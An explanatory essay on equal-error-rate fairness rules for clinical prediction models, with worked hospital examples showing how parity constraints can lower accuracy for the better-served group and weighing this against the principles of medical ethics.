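# Equal error rates in clinical AI: the loss of accuracy for unprotected groups and the duty to benefit every patient

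## Error rates, protected groups and the duty to benefit patients

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk of having or developing a condition, and doctors use the estimate to decide whom to test, treat or watch more closely. These models range from short formulas that a doctor could work out by hand to machine-learning systems that draw on thousands of entries in the medical record. Many of them make more mistakes for some groups of patients than for others. Computer scientists have proposed formal rules against such gaps, and the best-known rules require equal error rates in every group. A developer can meet such a rule by improving the model for the group it serves badly, but this is often hard, so the developer instead makes the model worse for the group it serves well. Researchers disagree about whether reducing accuracy in this way is acceptable in medicine.

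### From the record to the treatment

*Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) describes an imaginary hospital that wants to warn its rapid response team about inpatients who will need intensive care within six hours. The developers collect old records of patients who did and did not deteriorate. Each record supplies features (age, heart rate, blood results and so on) and a label, the recorded outcome. A learning algorithm fits a function from features to label. For a new patient, the function returns a score between 0 and 1, which the hospital treats as a risk. The hospital also picks a decision threshold. A score at or above it sets off an alert, and the team comes to the bedside and decides whether to move the patient.

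Clinicians decide how to act on a model's predictions, and they can make errors of their own. Rajkomar and colleagues describe two biases that can cause such errors. Automation bias occurs when clinicians trust a model too much and stop looking for the patients it misses. Dismissal bias occurs when they have seen so many false alarms that they ignore the true ones.

Suppose the hospital runs its model on 1,000 patients and then waits to see their outcomes. The numbers below are invented.

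| Predicted risk | Patients | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The prevalence of a condition is the share of patients who have it, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. With the threshold at 20%, the model flags the 200 patients in the 20% and 40% rows. Sixty of them go on to deteriorate. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, so it is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags: 140 out of 900, about 16%. (Many papers report specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false positive rate.)

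If the hospital lowers the threshold to 10%, it catches 90 of the 100 deteriorating patients, but false alarms rise from 140 to 410. Any given model involves this trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, and the right balance depends on the disease. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Fletcher, Nakeshimana and Olubeko, 2021) compares a test for strep throat with a test for HIV. Strep is common and mild, and doctors readily prescribe antibiotics for it, so a clinic will accept false positives to avoid missing cases. A false positive for HIV can bring stigma and distress, so a clinic may accept more missed cases to avoid false positives. The HIV example is arguable, since a clinic can follow a sensitive first test with a confirmatory one, but the right balance still depends on the disease.

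The share of patients a model classifies correctly is a poor summary of its performance. In the hypothetical ward, the model is right for 82% of patients. A model that never flagged anyone would be right for 90%, because 900 of the 1,000 patients do not deteriorate, but it would be useless. In the literature on clinical models, a loss of "accuracy" therefore usually means a fall in sensitivity, a rise in false positives, or a fall in one of two other measures that do not depend on a threshold.

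The AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The patient who deteriorated had the higher score in 72,000 of them, counting ties as half, so the AUROC is 0.80. Random scoring would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1.

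The other is calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk. The ward's model is perfectly calibrated: of the 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, exactly 20 deteriorated, and the other rows match as well. A model can rank patients correctly and still be poorly calibrated. If a programming error halved every score, the order of the patients and the AUROC would stay the same, but only the patients in the bottom row would still reach the 20% threshold, and the model would catch 40 deteriorating patients instead of 60. Real models have had calibration errors in opposite directions for different groups. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) cites the Framingham Offspring Risk Score for type 2 diabetes, which overestimated risk for non-Hispanic White patients and underestimated it for non-Hispanic Black patients.

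### Protected and unprotected groups

A protected group is a group defined by a trait that a fairness rule covers. Rajkomar and colleagues use the term for populations that have suffered human and structural biases in the past. Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *What is Fair?*, list the traits that health researchers commonly use: age, race, disability, marital status, national origin, sex and socioeconomic status. A few of these get most of the attention. Of the 467 papers that Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, 56% examined race or ethnicity, 52% sex or gender and 30% age. The unprotected group is the group that the protected group is compared with, often the majority.

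The model usually performs better for the unprotected group. This may be because the training data include too few patients from the protected group for the algorithm to learn their patterns, or because their records have more gaps as a result of more fragmented care. The features may also carry less information about them, as with photographs of melanoma on dark skin.

Now split the invented ward into 800 unprotected and 200 protected patients, with the threshold back at 20%.

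| | Unprotected group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 |
| Deteriorated | 80 | 20 |
| Flagged by the model | 160 | 40 |
| Flagged and deteriorated | 52 | 8 |
| Flagged, did not deteriorate | 108 | 32 |
| Sensitivity | 65% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 18% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Suppose that 10% of patients deteriorate in both groups, but the protected patients' records are thinner, so the model separates high-risk from low-risk patients less sharply in that group. No protected patient scores 40%, and 110 of the 200 score 10%, just under the alert threshold. Eleven of those 110 deteriorate, more than half of all the deteriorating patients in their group. The scores are still calibrated in both groups, since 11 in 110 is 10%. A model's scores can therefore match the actual rates of deterioration in both groups while the model misses a much larger share of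 one group's emergencies.

Sometimes the majority group has the higher error rate. Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025), in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, built a model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care, using records from a hospital in Bern. The model did worse for men, although they made up 65% of the patients in the data. In a comparison of 1,000 men and 1,000 women with the same number of failures, it missed 23 more among the men. Hoche and colleagues thought the gap small enough that a hospital might accept it. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, go further and defend the use of algorithms that perform better for traditionally disadvantaged groups, even though the standard fairness measures count such algorithms as unfair. A rule that demands equal error rates applies whichever group is ahead, so for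 the Bern model it would favour men.

### Parity criteria

A parity constraint requires some measure of a model to be equal across groups. Developers can build it into training or impose it afterwards by adjusting the model's thresholds. Three criteria are common, and symbols make them easier to distinguish. Let *Y* = 1 if the patient deteriorates and 0 if not. Let *D* = 1 if the model flags the patient and 0 if not. Let *A* = 0 for the unprotected group and *A* = 1 for the protected group. P(*X* | *Z*) is the probability of *X* given *Z*.

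Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

P(*D* = 1 | *A* = 0) = P(*D* = 1 | *A* = 1)

The invented ward satisfies demographic parity exactly, because the model flags 20% of each group (160 of 800 unprotected patients and 40 of 200 protected patients). Many of the protected patients it flags are not sick, but demographic parity ignores who turns out to be sick. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) make this objection in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, and add that the criterion rules out even a perfect model wherever the condition is more common in one group. This second problem is acute in medicine. Gao and colleagues give the example of multiple sclerosis, which is more common in women than in men. Because of such differences, health researchers seldom use demographic parity. It is easier to justify where the labels themselves are suspect.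 If doctors used to send too few African American women for cardiac catheterization, a model that accurately predicts the old referrals will repeat the error, and Rajkomar and colleagues suggest that equal referral rates could be the better target there.

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires equal sensitivity:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = 0) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = 1)

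*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* uses lending as an example, where *Y* = 1 stands for people who would repay a loan and the opportunity is getting one. In a hospital, *Y* = 1 is a bad outcome and the opportunity is an alert, so patients who are going to deteriorate should have the same chance of a warning whatever their group. The ward does not meet this standard, because 65% of deteriorating patients in one group get an alert, compared with 40% in the other.

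Equalized odds adds the patients who will not deteriorate, and requires an equal false positive rate as well:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *A* = 0) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *A* = 1)

Under equalized odds, patients with the same outcome have the same chance of an alert, whatever their group. The ward fails this test too, though its false positive rates differ by only about three percentage points. Gao and colleagues say that equal opportunity may be preferable when missed cases do the most harm, and equalized odds when false alarms matter too. They cite an assessment of rapid COVID-19 screening tools for emergency departments that used equalized odds because unequal rates of missed cases can leave some groups poorly monitored, and unequal false positive rates may lead to more needless tests for some groups.

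A perfect model satisfies equalized odds, but so does a model that flags everybody or one that flags nobody, as Hardt and colleagues point out. They sought the best model that meets the condition, but the condition itself only compares groups with each other. It sets no minimum for how well the model must work for anyone.

Of the 435 papers in Liu and colleagues' review that judged fairness between groups, about 80% compared how well models performed for each group, using measures such as sensitivity, and 31% compared how often models flagged people in each group.

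### The four principles of medical ethics

The usual modern statement of doctors' duties to patients comes from the philosophers Beauchamp and Childress, in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (2026), first published in 1979 and now in its ninth edition. They defend four principles. Respect for autonomy means letting patients make informed, voluntary choices about their own care. Nonmaleficence means not harming them. Beneficence means acting for their good, which includes preventing and removing harm. Justice means giving people what is due to them, and in health care it mostly concerns the fair distribution of scarce resources.

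The principles have no fixed ranking. McCormick, in *Principles of Bioethics*, explains that each is a prima facie duty, binding unless it conflicts with a weightier duty in the case at hand. A surgeon is right to remove an infected appendix despite the risks of anaesthesia, because a ruptured appendix is far more dangerous. That case is easy because the same patient bears the risk and receives the benefit.

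Equal error rates connect most naturally with justice. McCormick reports the common view that people who are equals should qualify for equal treatment. Two patients who are both about to deteriorate need an alert equally, so it seems unjust for one to have a 65% chance of getting it and the other 40% because of a difference in race. Rajkomar and colleagues treat equal performance as a form of distributive justice, but this is one reading of justice among several. McCormick also lists distribution by need, effort, contribution, merit and the free market, and none of these is a rule about error rates.

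Beneficence counts against that reading. McCormick notes that physicians have no strict duty to benefit strangers but do have one to benefit patients already under their care. Everyone the ward's model scores, in both groups, is already under the ward's care. Suppose the developers have tried and failed to improve the model for the protected group. The hospital could still reach equal opportunity by suppressing 20 of the 52 correct alerts in the unprotected group, which would make sensitivity 40% in both groups. Twenty patients would lose a warning, and no protected patient would be better off. Philosophers call this levelling down. Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge in one sentence that equalized odds can be reached by lowering accuracy for the nonprotected group, "which undermines the principle of beneficence". They also acknowledge that the alternative, a lower threshold for the protected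 group, would catch more of its deteriorating patients but send more false alarms for the group, until clinicians began to discount its alerts in particular.

It is less clear whether the hospital that suppresses those alerts also breaches nonmaleficence. The unprotected patients may still be better off than they were before the hospital used any model, in which case it has only given them a smaller benefit than it could have. But if the baseline is the better model that the developers already had, the hospital has taken something away from them. The choice of baseline matters because most philosophers consider the duty not to harm stricter than the duty to benefit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, rules against harm must be followed impartially, while rules of beneficence need not always be.

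The four principles can be used to describe this conflict but not to resolve it. McCormick reports the philosopher Bernard Gert's objection that there is no agreed method for cases where two of the principles conflict. Hoche and colleagues, who work in the same tradition, give neither fairness nor accuracy automatic priority and leave the balance to judgments about patients' well-being. Their one general limit is that a correction for fairness should not make a model perform worse than the standard of care. In the invented ward, that limit leaves any number of correct alerts between 32 and 52 open to argument, unless the nurses were already catching more than 32 of those patients without the model.

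## How equalizing error rates can lower accuracy for one group

In the invented ward, the hospital chose to suppress correct alerts. In practice, the loss usually arises when an algorithm searches for the most accurate model that meets a parity constraint, and the developers may never check which group lost accuracy. People mostly agree on how these losses arise, even when they disagree about whether they are acceptable. Developers can apply the constraint to a trained model's outputs, during training, or when choosing among finished models.

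### Adjusting the outputs of a trained model

Hardt and colleagues adjust the model's decisions after training, using only each patient's score and group. Their method doesn't use the heart rate or blood results again, so it can't add any information about protected patients that the model missed.

A ROC curve shows which decisions a score can support. Each threshold produces a false positive rate and a sensitivity. Plot the first on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, join the points for all thresholds, and the result is the curve whose area is the AUROC. A good score has a curve that climbs steeply towards the top left corner, while random guessing gives a straight diagonal line. The two groups in the invented ward have these points:

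| Threshold | Unprotected: false positive rate | Unprotected: sensitivity | Protected: false positive rate | Protected: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 15% | 65% | 18% | 40% |
| 10% | 39% | 89% | 73% | 95% |
| Flag everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Equal opportunity only requires the two groups' points to be at the same height on this graph. If scores vary smoothly, the hospital can achieve that with a separate threshold for each group. Equalized odds requires the two points to be the same. Separate thresholds can achieve this only where the two curves meet, and the curves may not meet at a useful point.

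Hardt and colleagues solve this with randomization. They set two thresholds for a group, flag every patient above the higher one and nobody below the lower one, and flag patients in between at random with a fixed probability. This lets a hospital reach any point between a group's curve and the diagonal. If the ward wanted a false positive rate of 15% for its protected patients, it could keep the 20% threshold and ignore 16% of the alerts at random. This would lower the false positive rate from 18% to 15% and sensitivity from 40% to 34%.

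Randomization can only make a score less informative. *FROC* (2024), a paper on a similar method, explains that no adjustment after training can move a group's ROC curve above its current position. The ward can therefore lower sensitivity for its unprotected patients to 34% at a 15% false positive rate, but it cannot raise sensitivity for its protected patients to 65% at that rate.

Call the region that each group can reach *D*₀ for the unprotected group and *D*₁ for the protected group. A model that satisfies equalized odds has to operate at a point in both regions:

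(false positive rate, sensitivity) ∈ *D*₀ ∩ *D*₁

The upper edge of this overlap is whichever curve is lower at each false positive rate. If one group has the lower curve throughout, everyone gets that group's performance. If the curves cross, the group that is harder to predict changes at the crossing, so either group may lose performance, depending on the false positive rate the hospital chooses.

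Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which predicted default less accurately for minority borrowers than for white ones. A lender that met equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the maximum profit. Under equalized odds it kept only 80.2%, because equalized odds requires a model to classify everyone "as poorly as the hardest group". Equal opportunity reduced profit less because the lender could still use its better information about white borrowers to turn away those who would default. Hardt and colleagues recommend their adjustment only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

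### A worked example

Suppose a screening model is used on two groups of 1,000 patients, an unprotected group A and a protected group B, with 100 sick patients in each. The false positive rate is 10% in both, so each group has 90 false alarms. Sensitivity is 90% in A and 70% in B, so the model misses 10 sick patients in A and 30 in B.

The hospital can reach equalized odds without touching B. It keeps the model's decisions for a random 75% of A's patients. For the other 25% it ignores the model and flags one patient in ten by lottery. The new rates for A are:

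Sensitivity = 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%

False positive rate = 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 10% = 10%

The lottery covers 250 patients, about 25 of whom are sick. The model would have caught 22 or 23 of them, and the lottery catches two or three. Missed cases in group A rise from 10 to 30 and false alarms stay at 90, so group A gains nothing from the lottery, and group B's results stay the same.

A hospital is unlikely to run an open lottery like this. But any method that leaves A with 70% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate lowers accuracy for A by the same amount, including training a less informative model for A.

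The hospital could instead lower the threshold for B. Assume that B reaches 90% sensitivity only at a false positive rate of 45%. The model then finds 20 more sick patients in B, but false alarms rise from 90 to 405, or about 16 more for each extra case found. The change satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds, because A's false positive rate is still 10%. To equalize false positive rates too, the hospital would have to accept 315 extra false alarms in A without finding any more of its sick patients.

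| | A: missed cases | A: false alarms | B: missed cases | B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| A lowered to B's rates | 30 | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| B raised to 90% sensitivity | 10 | 90 | 10 | 405 |
| Both at 90% sensitivity and 45% false positives | 10 | 405 | 10 | 405 |

Whether raising sensitivity for group B helps the group depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed cases. If a false alarm means a repeat blood test and a missed case means a late cancer diagnosis, catching one more case is probably worth 16 false alarms. If each false alarm leads to a risky biopsy, the change could do group B more harm than good.

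### Adding a penalty during training

Developers can also build the constraint into the training. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, give the general form. The algorithm looks for the model that minimizes

average prediction loss + λ*R*

where the prediction loss measures how far the predictions are from the outcomes, *R* measures how far the model is from parity, and λ sets how much parity counts. With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. Pfohl and colleagues tried ten values of λ between 0.001 and 10.

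One simple version of *R* compares average predictions among patients who had the same outcome. In the invented ward, the patients who deteriorated had an average score of 25.6% in the unprotected group, 13.6% in the protected group and 23.2% overall. *R* adds up the squared differences between each group's average and the overall average. For equalized odds, it also does this for patients who did not deteriorate. Training can shrink *R* by raising the scores of deteriorating protected patients, but the model can do this selectively only if their records contain enough information to distinguish them from other patients. Training can also shrink *R* easily by lowering the scores of deteriorating unprotected patients. A model that gives every patient the same score has an *R* of zero but a high prediction loss.

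The strictest version of the penalty pushes the distribution of scores among patients with the same outcome to be identical in every group. Pfohl and colleagues note that this amounts to identical ROC curves, so the earlier argument about the lower curve seems to apply again. But adjustment after training takes the curves as fixed, whereas training can change them, and a penalty might in principle lead the algorithm to features that predict better for the protected group. Training with a penalty therefore tends to level down, but doesn't have to. The tendency was strong in Pfohl and colleagues' hospital and insurance records, where penalties on error rates lowered performance for nearly every group. They caution that an explicit parity constraint might lower performance less than a penalty does.

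*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer penalty that targets the worst-served group. At each training step, the method finds the group whose sick patients have the lowest average predicted risk and penalizes the model if those patients do not score above the healthy patients in the batch. It then does the reverse for the group whose healthy patients have the highest average predicted risk. This design is more promising because the model can lower the penalty by separating sick from healthy patients better in the group where it does worst. On two sets of medical images, the gaps between groups narrowed and overall AUROC fell by less than 0.01. However, the gaps are measured as ratios between the worst and best groups, and the AUROC covers all patients together, so these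 figures alone do not show whether the best-served group lost sensitivity.

### Choosing among finished models

Developers rarely train just one model. They train many versions with different settings and pick one, and a parity rule at this stage can have the same effect as a penalty. Suppose three finished models have the following AUROCs:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
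| Model 2 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Model 3 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

A developer who wants the smallest gap would pick model 3, although both of the other models are better for both groups.

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), a benchmark for medical imaging, compares three other ways of choosing a model. The most common is to take the model with the best overall performance, which tends to favour the majority and would probably mean model 1 if most patients were in group A. The second is to consider only models on the Pareto front, meaning those where no group could do better without another doing worse, and take the one with the best result for its worst-served group. That would be model 2. The third is to take the model closest to a hypothetical ideal that matches the best result any model achieved for each group. None of these methods would select model 3.

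Zong and colleagues trained more than 7,000 models and found that the rule for selecting a model could make a significant difference to fairness, while bias-reduction algorithms did not significantly outperform ordinary training. So choosing the model with the smallest gap between groups can lower accuracy for one group without improving it for another, even if the developer never uses a fairness algorithm.

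### Why the most accurate equal model usually takes from the better-served group

A parity constraint sets no minimum level of performance, so developers must choose one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that levelling down comes from how they choose. They usually pick the most accurate model that is equal enough, and changing the model's least certain decisions in both groups achieves equality with the smallest loss of accuracy.

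The reason is easiest to see with the measure of value from Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They wrote about judges deciding whom to detain before trial, but the calculation carries over to patients. Count each sick patient flagged as worth 1, and let every flag cost *c*, whether or not the patient is sick. The expected value of flagging a patient with risk *p* is then

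*p* − *c*

so it is worth flagging everybody whose risk is above *c*, and nobody below it. A threshold of 20% corresponds to *c* = 0.2. Flagging a sick patient has a net value of 0.8 and a false alarm costs 0.2, so the hospital is willing to accept four false alarms to find one sick patient. Plain accuracy, which counts all errors equally, corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

Patients whose risk is close to the threshold contribute almost nothing to the total, because *p* − *c* is close to zero. Suppose groups A and B have the same number of sick patients, A has higher sensitivity, and the hospital has to close the gap. It starts with B's patients just under 20%, who are cheap to flag. It then has to move on to patients with lower risks:

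- To find one more sick patient among B's patients at 10% risk, the hospital has to flag ten people. One is sick and nine are false alarms. The value is 10 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −1.0.
- To miss one more sick patient among A's patients at 25% risk, the hospital has to stop flagging four people. It loses one correct alert and avoids three false alarms. The value lost is 4 × (0.25 − 0.20) = 0.2.

Adding an alert for one more sick patient in group B narrows the gap as much as removing an alert for one in group A, but the removal reduces total value by only a fifth as much. An algorithm that maximizes total value under an equality rule will therefore raise B's detection rate part of the way and lower A's to meet it. It will not raise B's rate all the way to A's original rate, because that would reduce total value more.

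Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in general that, without a constraint, the best rule applies one threshold to everybody. If groups must have equal false positive rates, or equal shares of people flagged, the best rule still flags people above a threshold, but the threshold differs by group. Hardt and colleagues derived the same form for equal sensitivity. The thresholds usually differ even when the groups have the same average risk, as in the ward, because risks can be more spread out in one group than in the other. Such differences in how risk is distributed are also why calibrated scores and equal error rates tend to conflict.

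Mittelstadt and colleagues tested whether standard software behaves this way by running the introductory example from Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, with three different parity rules on income data. They let the model grow somewhat more complex than the example does, so that it could treat the groups differently. Each rule raised the measure it equalized for the group that was behind and lowered it for the group that was ahead. They found the same pattern in an example from IBM's toolkit, AI Fairness 360. These are only a few runs on non-medical data, but they follow the toolkits' own instructions closely. They also point out that researchers commonly report the gap between groups as a single number, which hides how much of the improvement came from making the leading group worse off.

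A better algorithm could avoid some of this loss but probably not all of it. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, derived an upper limit on the accuracy of any classifier that comes within a given distance of equalized odds. The limit depends on how the groups differ statistically, so no algorithm can exceed it. Developers could still change the limit with more or better data about the protected group.

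### Who gains and who loses

Equalizing error rates can make one group worse off without helping anyone, make one group worse off and another better off, or make every group worse off. These outcomes are easy to confuse because the gap narrows in all three. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, worked out when narrowing the gap can require each one. They define a group's error as its average loss from wrong decisions, and work out which pairs of errors, one for each group, are possible with the information available. They discard any pair if another possible pair has lower errors for both groups and a smaller gap. The remaining pairs form a frontier.

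When the hospital randomizes group A's results, group A loses accuracy and nobody gains. Liang and colleagues show that this is the only kind of trade on the frontier if the algorithm knows each patient's group. The algorithm can then use a separate rule for each group, so it can change either group's error without changing the other's. The worse-off group stays at its lowest possible error along the whole frontier, and the only remaining choice is how much to raise the error of the better-off group.

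When a model knows each patient's group, changing group A's threshold does nothing for group B. Improving sensitivity for B requires flagging more of B's patients, which also produces more false alarms in that group. Mittelstadt and colleagues make a similar point with a lung cancer model that misses more cases among Black patients. A hospital could first flag more Black patients for follow-up, accepting some false alarms. Taking white patients off the follow-up list to close the rest of the gap would be a separate step that benefits no Black patient.

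One group can gain at another's expense when the groups have to share something, such as a single model that cannot distinguish between them or a fixed number of intensive care beds. Liang and colleagues find that a shared model leads to this trade-off when its inputs are "group-balanced", meaning that the best algorithm for each group has a lower error for that group than for the other. Moving from the best algorithm for group A towards the best one for group B then lowers B's error and raises A's, and there is never a reason to raise both.

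Inputs are group-skewed when even the algorithm that is best for one group is more accurate for the other. Liang and colleagues suggest that inputs could be group-skewed if the same measurements matter in both groups but hospitals record them more accurately for high-income patients. The fairness-accuracy frontier then includes a stretch where both groups' errors rise while the gap between them shrinks. Someone who cares enough about equality could prefer a point on that stretch, and Liang and colleagues take no position on whether they should.

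Many losses that affect every group have a simpler cause, which is a poor choice of model. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a review of fairness methods for computer vision by Zietlow and colleagues, in which none of the published methods had measured error rates on data held back from training. Large image models can memorize their training images, so their training error is close to zero for every group and can't be used to predict how they will do on new images. The methods narrowed the gaps between groups, but Mittelstadt and colleagues think this was probably because the models had become worse in general. Most of the methods reduced average sensitivity for every group. *Patient-Conditioned Adaptive Offsets for Reliable Diagnosis across Subgroups* (2026), a more recent paper on medical imaging, still lists lower accuracy for all groups among the known problems of fairness methods.

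The gap between groups can shrink without a loss for anyone. *FairGen* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic medical images to the training data. In one comparison, this raised the AUROC for male patients, the lagging group, from 0.71 to 0.74, which accounted for most of the fairness gain. The added images give the model more to learn from, so the arguments about fixed scores do not rule out this kind of improvement.

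A group can also gain on the measure that the rule equalizes and still end up worse off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives an example with a treatment that has side effects. Going untreated has a value of −0.4, treatment without side effects 0, and treatment with side effects −0.8. Treatment is worthwhile only for patients with at least a 50% chance of avoiding side effects. Fewer minority patients have such good odds, so a rule that requires equal treatment rates makes doctors treat some minority patients who are likely to be harmed. Treating a minority patient with a 40% chance of avoiding side effects lowers that patient's expected value from −0.4 to −0.48. If doctors also treat fewer majority patients to meet the rule, both groups are worse off. The rule in this example is demographic parity, but false alarms can have a similar effect under equal opportunity if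 they lead to harmful treatment.

Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, generalize the problem using a model of bank lending. A regulator who imposes a parity rule has to assume how much people benefit from a decision, and that assumption will never be exactly right. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the rule still helps the disadvantaged group if the regulator correctly identifies that group. If the regulator misidentifies it, the rule can harm the group it was meant to protect.

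Doctors' behaviour can produce the same result. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models doctors who want to help their patients but are also paid for using an AI tool. In this model, requiring equal accuracy can harm disadvantaged patients by distorting doctors' decisions about when to use the tool, even if the groups differ only in the cost of improving the algorithm for them.

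## The case for equal error rates

Supporters of equal error rates know that the rule can lower accuracy for the better-served group. Hardt and colleagues measured the loss in their own case study and still defended the rule. Supporters have to explain why a hospital should care about anything besides how many patients its model helps. The invented ward is their hardest case, because the hospital suppresses 20 correct alerts for unprotected patients without helping any protected patient. Philosophers call the complaint about such cases the levelling-down objection.

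### Equal claims to an alert

The ward's model is much less likely to warn about a deteriorating patient from the protected group. Supporters of parity object that patients are normally entitled to care because they need it, so patients with the same need have an equal claim to an alert.

The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness makes this complaint more precise. He holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is a duty owed to a particular person, not a general reason to do good. If two patients have equal claims to a single kidney, nobody can satisfy both, but a lottery at least gives them equal chances.

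Another philosopher, Sune Holm, applied this theory to algorithms in 2022. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reconstruct the argument in three steps:

1. If a decision-maker cannot satisfy equal claims, it is fair to give the claimants equal chances.
2. Equal error rates give the claimants equal chances.
3. So a decision-maker who equalizes the right error rate is being fair.

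Step 1 applies when information is lacking as well as when resources are scarce. The ward can't alert the team to only the right 100 patients, because it doesn't know who they are. If patients have a claim to the team's attention because they are about to deteriorate, the hospital should equalize sensitivity, but if their claim came from being flagged, it should ensure that flagged patients are equally likely to be sick in both groups. Holm thinks claims rest on outcomes, which is plausible in medicine, since patients need a kidney because theirs are failing and not because a computer predicted it.

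Castro and Loi reject step 2. Sensitivity is a ratio for a whole group and need not match any one patient's chance of an alert. Most clinical models are deterministic, so the same record always produces the same score, and that chance is in effect either zero or one. Equal rates by sex and by race can also hide unequal rates in smaller groups. Suppose that each of four groups has 100 sick patients, and a model finds 80 of the Black men, 40 of the Black women, 40 of the white men and 80 of the white women. Sensitivity is 60% for men, women, Black patients and white patients alike, but the model finds only 40% of the sick Black women.

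This objection defeats the claim that parity guarantees fair chances, but parity still matters. If every sick patient had the same chance of an alert, the group rates would match too, apart from luck. A gap too large to be luck therefore shows that some chances are unequal, although matching rates are only weak evidence that chances are equal. This makes it more useful to check for gaps in error rates than to make equal rates a target. Hardt and colleagues say something similar when they present their criteria as a way of finding concerns that need further scrutiny.

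Grote and Keeling, in *On Algorithmic Fairness in Medical Practice*, also rely on Broome. They say that patients have a claim on a medical resource if they need it, so an algorithm that detects need better in one group will lead to unfair allocation. They favour error ratio parity, a standard from the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. They take it to mean that the harms of errors should fall equally on each group, even if the error rates differ. On this view, a skin cancer model could miss slightly more cancers among Black patients and raise slightly more false alarms among white patients, and still be fair if the harms were equal. Applying the standard would require deciding how many needless biopsies are as harmful as one missed melanoma, which Grote and Keeling leave open.

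They also think it matters who makes the final decision. If an algorithm assigns hospital beds by itself, its bias directly makes the allocation unfair. They consider a model's bias "morally uninteresting" if a clinician knows that the model is less accurate for one group and properly corrects for this. Nurses on the invented ward could check the protected patients more often because those patients' records contain little information. The service might then be fair even with unequal error rates in the model, and a rule about the model alone would not account for this.

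When the hospital suppresses the 20 alerts, fairness in Broome's sense improves because it is comparative, even though 20 claims are less well satisfied and none is better satisfied. Grote and Keeling admit that a purely formal standard has this problem. A supporter of equal error rates can reasonably answer that fairness is only one consideration and that the good of the 20 patients outweighs it here, but this answer gives up the strict rule. The gap remains unfair, and the hospital has a duty to work on it, but not by just any means.

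### Making the developer pay for poor data

Hardt and colleagues make a more practical argument. A lender that only wants profit may find that a small group isn't worth the effort of classifying well, so creditworthy people in that group don't get loans. These applicants can't fix the problem because they don't control the lender's data or model. A parity rule makes the lender lose money when it classifies a group badly, and the lender can invest in better data. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected class to the decision-maker.

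The invented ward shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose better records would make the model as accurate for protected patients as it is for unprotected ones, with a sensitivity of 65%. Without a parity rule, the hospital would find 13 of the 20 deteriorating protected patients instead of 8, a gain of five. Now suppose the hospital has lowered sensitivity for the unprotected group to 40% to meet equalized odds. With better records, it would find the same five extra patients and could also restore the 20 alerts lost in the unprotected group, for a total gain of 25. If the protected group were a tenth of the size, the gain would be half a patient without the rule and about 20 with it. Hardt and colleagues argue more generally that, under equalized odds, the loss from classifying a small group badly is not proportional to the group's size, so the developer has a strong reason not to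 ignore it.

The argument is weaker in a hospital than in a bank, for two reasons. First, a bank that classifies badly loses its own money, but in the ward the 20 unprotected patients lose their warnings. The hospital suffers only as far as it cares about them or fears for its reputation or revenue. The company that built the model may suffer even less, although it is often the one that could collect more data. Second, mistakes have different effects. Hardt and colleagues note that under equal opportunity a badly classified group is treated better than others, because more of its members who will default get loans anyway. Those borrowers may be glad of the money, but a healthy patient who gets a false alarm and an unnecessary trip to intensive care has not been treated better.

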